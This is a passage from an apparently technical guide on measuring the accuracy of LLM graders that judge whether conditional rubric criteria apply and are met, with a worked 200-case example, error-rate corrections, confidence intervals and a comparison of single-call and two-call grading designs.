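The separate fields in step 4 matter because many graders consider applicability without recording it. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) prompts the grader to judge whether a rule is relevant before marking a violation, but the output lists only violated rules. It therefore doesn't distinguish rules that the reply followed from rules that never applied. *SKILLAXE* (Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2026) uses a better format to check whether agents follow written instructions. Its evaluator gives each rule a relevance value of 0 or 1 and a separate adherence value between 0 and 1, and only relevant rules count toward the score.

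### A worked example with 200 cases

Suppose a team has labeled 200 cases, none of them "cannot tell", and obtained these invented results.

| Correct verdict | Grader: not applicable | Grader: met | Grader: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | 60 | 5 | 15 | 80 |
| Met | 8 | 66 | 6 | 80 |
| Unmet | 12 | 8 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 79 | 41 | 200 |

To measure applicability, the team merges "met" and "unmet" into "applies". The grader is right on 60 cases that don't apply and 100 that do, so its accuracy is 160/200, or 80%. The grader and the reference labels each mark 80 cases not applicable, which gives

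pₑ = 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52

κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

The wrong application rate is 20/80, or 25%. The grader wrongly excludes 8 of the 80 met cases (10%) and 12 of the 40 unmet cases (30%). It is three times as likely to wrongly exclude an unmet case as a met one, which tends to inflate scores.

Both the grader and the reference labels treat 100 cases as applicable. The grader's fulfillment verdict is right in 86 of them. The reference labels call 72 of the 100 met and the grader calls 74 met, so

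pₑ = 0.72 × 0.74 + 0.28 × 0.26 = 0.606

κ = (0.86 − 0.606) / (1 − 0.606) = 0.65

The grader gets 54 of the 200 verdicts (27%) wrong, but a team that compared only pass rates would think it was almost perfect. The true pass rate is 80/120, or 0.667, and the grader's is 79/120, or 0.658. In the denominator, the 20 wrong applications replace the 20 wrong exclusions. In the numerator, the grader loses 14 met cases (8 excluded and 6 failed) and gains 13 that it shouldn't have counted (8 wrong passes and 5 wrong applications).

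This balance depends on the mix of cases. Suppose the team adds 400 cases where the criterion doesn't apply, and the grader makes errors at the same rates. It marks 25 of the new cases met and 75 unmet, so its pass rate falls to 104/220, or 0.47, while the true pass rate stays at 0.667. A reusable rubric could easily produce such a mix if most of its criteria are irrelevant to most prompts.

Once the team knows the error rates, it can correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a correction for two labels and extend it to three or more. If x, y and z are the true numbers of not applicable, met and unmet cases, the grader's totals for the 600 cases should satisfy

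0.75x + 0.10y + 0.30z = 380

0.0625x + 0.825y + 0.20z = 104

0.1875x + 0.075y + 0.50z = 116

The coefficients are the rates from the 200-case table. For example, the grader marks "not applicable" in 75% of the cases where the criterion doesn't apply. Solving the equations gives x = 480, y = 80 and z = 40, so the true pass rate is 0.667. In practice the answer would be less exact, because the error rates are estimates.

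The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same on new data, which may not be true when the replies come from a different model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured graders' J (1 minus the sum of the wrong pass rate and the wrong fail rate) on answers to exam questions. On mathematics, the grader Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.67 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.64 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. On biology, the figures were 0.53 and 0.18. In one subject, applying the same error rates to both models made the weaker one appear better. A team that compares models should therefore label replies from each of them.

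### The cases missing from the 86%

The fulfillment accuracy of 86% leaves out the 20 applicable cases that the grader excluded. Twelve of those 20 are unmet, compared with 28 of the 100 it kept. The grader was right on 92% of the met cases it kept and 71% of the unmet ones. If these rates also held for the excluded cases, its accuracy over all 120 applicable cases would be 85%.

But the grader may do better or worse on the cases it excluded. Its accuracy over all 120 could be anywhere from 72%, if it got all 20 wrong, to 88%, if it got them all right. The excluded cases could be harder, as they seemed to be in Rao and Callison-Burch's results for specificity, or easier. For example, a grader that excludes the medicine criterion because the reply never mentions warfarin would easily detect that the reply contains no warning.

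To find out, the team tells the grader that the condition holds and asks for a fulfillment verdict on all 120 truly applicable cases. It should include the 100 cases that already have verdicts, because the new prompt may change some of those verdicts. Suppose they all stay the same, and of the 20 cases it had excluded, the grader passes 6 of the 8 that are met and 4 of the 12 that are unmet. It is then right on 14 of the 20, which brings its accuracy to 100/120, or 83%, with a kappa of 0.62.

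A similar omission can hide disagreements between graders. To find the most contested parts of each rubric, Han and Kim compared the graders' verdicts in pairs but skipped every pair that included "not applicable". If three graders always pass a criterion and the other two always call it not applicable, its disagreement rate is zero. Their method would never select that criterion for rewriting, even though the graders disagree about whether it applies.

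### Replacing the grader's labels with human ones

Error rates don't show how much each kind of error changes the score. To measure this, the team recalculates the pass rate with human labels in place of the grader's, first for applicability and then for fulfillment. The calculation needs the extra fulfillment verdicts because the human applicability labels add back the 20 cases that the grader had excluded.

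| Applicability labels | Fulfillment labels | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | Grader | 79/120 = 0.658 |
| Human | Grader | 84/120 = 0.700 |
| Human | Human | 80/120 = 0.667 |
| Grader | Human | 77/120 = 0.642 |

Correcting the applicability errors raises the pass rate by 5/120, and then correcting the fulfillment errors lowers it by 4/120. Because the two kinds of error partly offset each other, a team that fixed only the applicability errors would have a better grader but a less accurate average. The resulting pass rate of 0.700 is further from the true rate than the original 0.658.

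The order of the replacements also matters. Correcting fulfillment first lowers the pass rate by 2/120, and correcting applicability then raises it by 3/120. Averaged over the two orders, applicability errors lowered the score by 4/120 (0.033) and fulfillment errors raised it by 3/120 (0.025).

For the last row of the table, the calculation keeps the grader's verdicts of 5 met and 15 unmet in the 20 cases where the grader wrongly applied a criterion, because those cases have no correct fulfillment label. Annotators could instead ignore the condition and judge whether the reply does what the requirement describes.

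If the scores will serve as training rewards, the average matters less than how replies to the same prompt compare. The team can make the same replacements within each group of replies and count how often the best-scoring reply changes. An applicability error that lowers every score in the group by the same amount would correctly count as harmless.

Researchers use similar designs in other fields. *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?* (2026) puts the correct result of one step into the model's prompt to find out which step causes the failures. *Can Large Language Models Detect Real-World Android Software Compliance Violations?* tests models on finding the relevant code, on judging it when given the location, and on doing both together. Giving a grader the correct applicability label in its prompt may also change how it reads the reply, so this isn't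 quite the same as replacing the label afterwards.

### Confidence intervals for rare labels

Even 200 cases leave the error rates fairly uncertain. These confidence intervals use the Wilson method, which works better for small samples than the usual formula based on the normal distribution.

| Error | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong application | 20 of 80 | 25% | 17% to 35% |
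| Wrong exclusion, met cases | 8 of 80 | 10% | 5% to 19% |
| Wrong exclusion, unmet cases | 12 of 40 | 30% | 18% to 45% |

The grader probably does exclude unmet cases more often, even though the last two intervals overlap slightly. A 95% interval for the difference itself, calculated from the two Wilson intervals, runs from about 5 to 36 percentage points. That range excludes zero, but it is too wide to show how large the difference is.

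Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the normal formula on simulated benchmarks. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails when a grader makes no errors. For example, if the grader recognizes all ten "not applicable" cases in a test, the normal formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%.

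The Wilson method assumes independent cases. When several cases come from the same conversation, a team can instead resample whole conversations with replacement thousands of times and recalculate the rates each time. Han and Kim did this with 10,000 resamples. For tests with few conversations, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that allows for differences between conversations, because simpler methods give intervals that are too narrow.

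When labeling time is limited, more of it should go to the correct labels on which the grader makes the most errors. Lee and colleagues suggest running a pilot with about ten cases for each correct label, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labeling time. In the worked example, a pilot would probably lead to labeling more unmet cases, since the grader gets half of them wrong.

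### Adding matched pairs

A random sample shows how often a grader misjudges applicability, but it can't show whether the grader uses the condition. To check that, the team writes a second version of perhaps 50 of the cases, changing only the sentence in the user's message that determines whether the condition is met, then counts the pairs in which the grader judges applicability correctly in both versions.

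Some of the edits will go wrong. If a fixed rule makes the edit, such as replacing "I take warfarin" with "I don't take any medicines", a program can check that the new text is exactly what the rule should produce. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) tried such a check on 50 items, some deliberately left unedited, and the program identified all 50 correctly. This check doesn't work when a language model writes the edits freely, because there is no exact text to compare against. It also doesn't show whether the condition has really changed, so annotators still have to label both sides of each pair. In the *PairPref* benchmark, revisions had apparently swapped the two sides of some pairs without anyone noticing.

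The pairs should include criteria with complicated wording. Sadhu and colleagues found that the complexity of the rules' sentences, rather than the presence of exceptions or cross-references, best predicted which areas of regulation had verdicts that depended most on the rule. Pairs built only from short, simple criteria could therefore misrepresent how the grader handles the rest of the rubric.

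### One call or two

A grader can use a single call, or a separate call for each question, to judge whether a criterion applies and whether the reply meets it. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies described here compares these two designs directly. Evidence on similar ways of dividing the work is mixed.

Separate calls allow the first to leave out the reply, so the grader can't use it to infer whether the condition applies. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) tested a related idea on models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task. Before seeing what the agent had done, the model described what success would look like, and then it judged the agent's work. This raised accuracy by up to 14 percentage points, and the share of failures that the model correctly rejected by up to 25 points. Dividing the work also helped in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which tested ways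 of finding omissions in clinical notes. With both judge models tested, a system that first listed the facts and then checked each one did better than a single call.

More calls don't always help, however. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) used a second call to have the same model review its first verdict, and the results got worse for nearly every combination of model and prompt. The models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, are now old, and the losses for the larger ones were small. The second call also repeated the original question instead of asking a narrower one, so the result is stronger evidence against asking the same question twice than against splitting it.

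Separating the calls can also change how strict a grader is. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six models 500 conversations and 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's specification. The models judged each rule once in its own call and once as part of the full list. Depending on the model, 64.9% to 78.9% of the rules had significantly different violation rates in the two settings, and for nearly all of these rules, the models found fewer violations when they saw the full list. In one conversation, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old, and the assistant said it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation of the rule against regulated advice when it saw that rule alone, but no violation of any rule when it saw all 57.

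There were no reference labels, so the stricter verdicts could be right or wrong. Some may come from applying a rule where it doesn't apply. For example, a model that sees only the rule about expressing uncertainty might demand it in a reply that has nothing to be uncertain about. That would fit Cisneros-Velarde's experiment, in which a model flagged wrong policies more often when it judged each one in a separate prompt. Both experiments separate rules from each other, rather than a rule's condition from its requirement. But they show that a team should test its grader with the same arrangement of calls it will use in practice.

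The main danger of using two calls is that a mistake in the first carries into the second. If the first call wrongly classifies the runner as taking a medicine, the second finds no warning and marks the criterion unmet. If the first call wrongly excludes the criterion for the woman on warfarin, the second never runs. Yang and colleagues found the same kind of carry-over within a single call, where GPT-5 often missed a violation because it had first chosen the wrong guideline.

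*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) gives the chance of at least one error in k steps as 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, if each step goes wrong independently with probability p. For three steps that are each 85% accurate, that chance is 39%. The formula overestimates the error rate for conditional criteria, because a correct "not applicable" needs no second step. In the worked example, multiplying the two accuracies, 80% and 86%, predicts that 31% of verdicts will be wrong, but only 27% are.

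Adding a second grader fixes only some of these errors. *Grading the Unannotated* (2026) describes a system that asks four yes-or-no questions in separate calls, so that its developers can adjust one without affecting the others. A second model rechecked the last two questions, but only for items that had passed the first two, and it lowered the grades of 6,449 out of 31,557 items. It could never raise a grade, and it did not recheck items that the first model had wrongly rejected on the first two questions. A grader that rechecks only the criteria it has marked applicable would likewise leave every wrong exclusion uncorrected.

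Separate steps make it easier to find the source of an error. In *Universal Legal Article Prediction via Tight Collaboration* (2025), a language model first matches the facts of a case to possible articles of law and then decides which of them apply. The second step caused 43.8% of the language model's errors on a Chinese dataset and 81.2% on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The developers could therefore see that they should work mainly on the second step for the European cases.

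A single call can also keep the two answers separate if the model has to fill in both fields before the final verdict. But a program should then compute the verdict from those fields, because a model's verdict can contradict its own explanation. Han and Kim tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on a two-step criterion that a reply fails if it asks the user follow-up questions. The model correctly explained that a reply consisting only of questions should fail, then marked the criterion as met.

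It is probably safest to ask both questions about every case in separate calls, even when the first answer is "not applicable", and have a program combine the answers. A mistake about the condition then can't affect the fulfillment verdict, and the team already has the extra verdicts it needs for replacing labels. This takes more calls than stopping after "not applicable". Each reply needs its own fulfillment call, but one applicability verdict can be reused for every reply to the same message.

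The team can easily test whether separate calls beat a combined call for a particular grader by running both designs on the 200 labeled cases. Only cases where exactly one design is right affect the comparison. If separate calls are right in 20 of these and the combined call in the other 10, separate calls are 5 percentage points more accurate overall. But if the designs were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 10% of the time, so the team would need more cases before paying for the extra calls.
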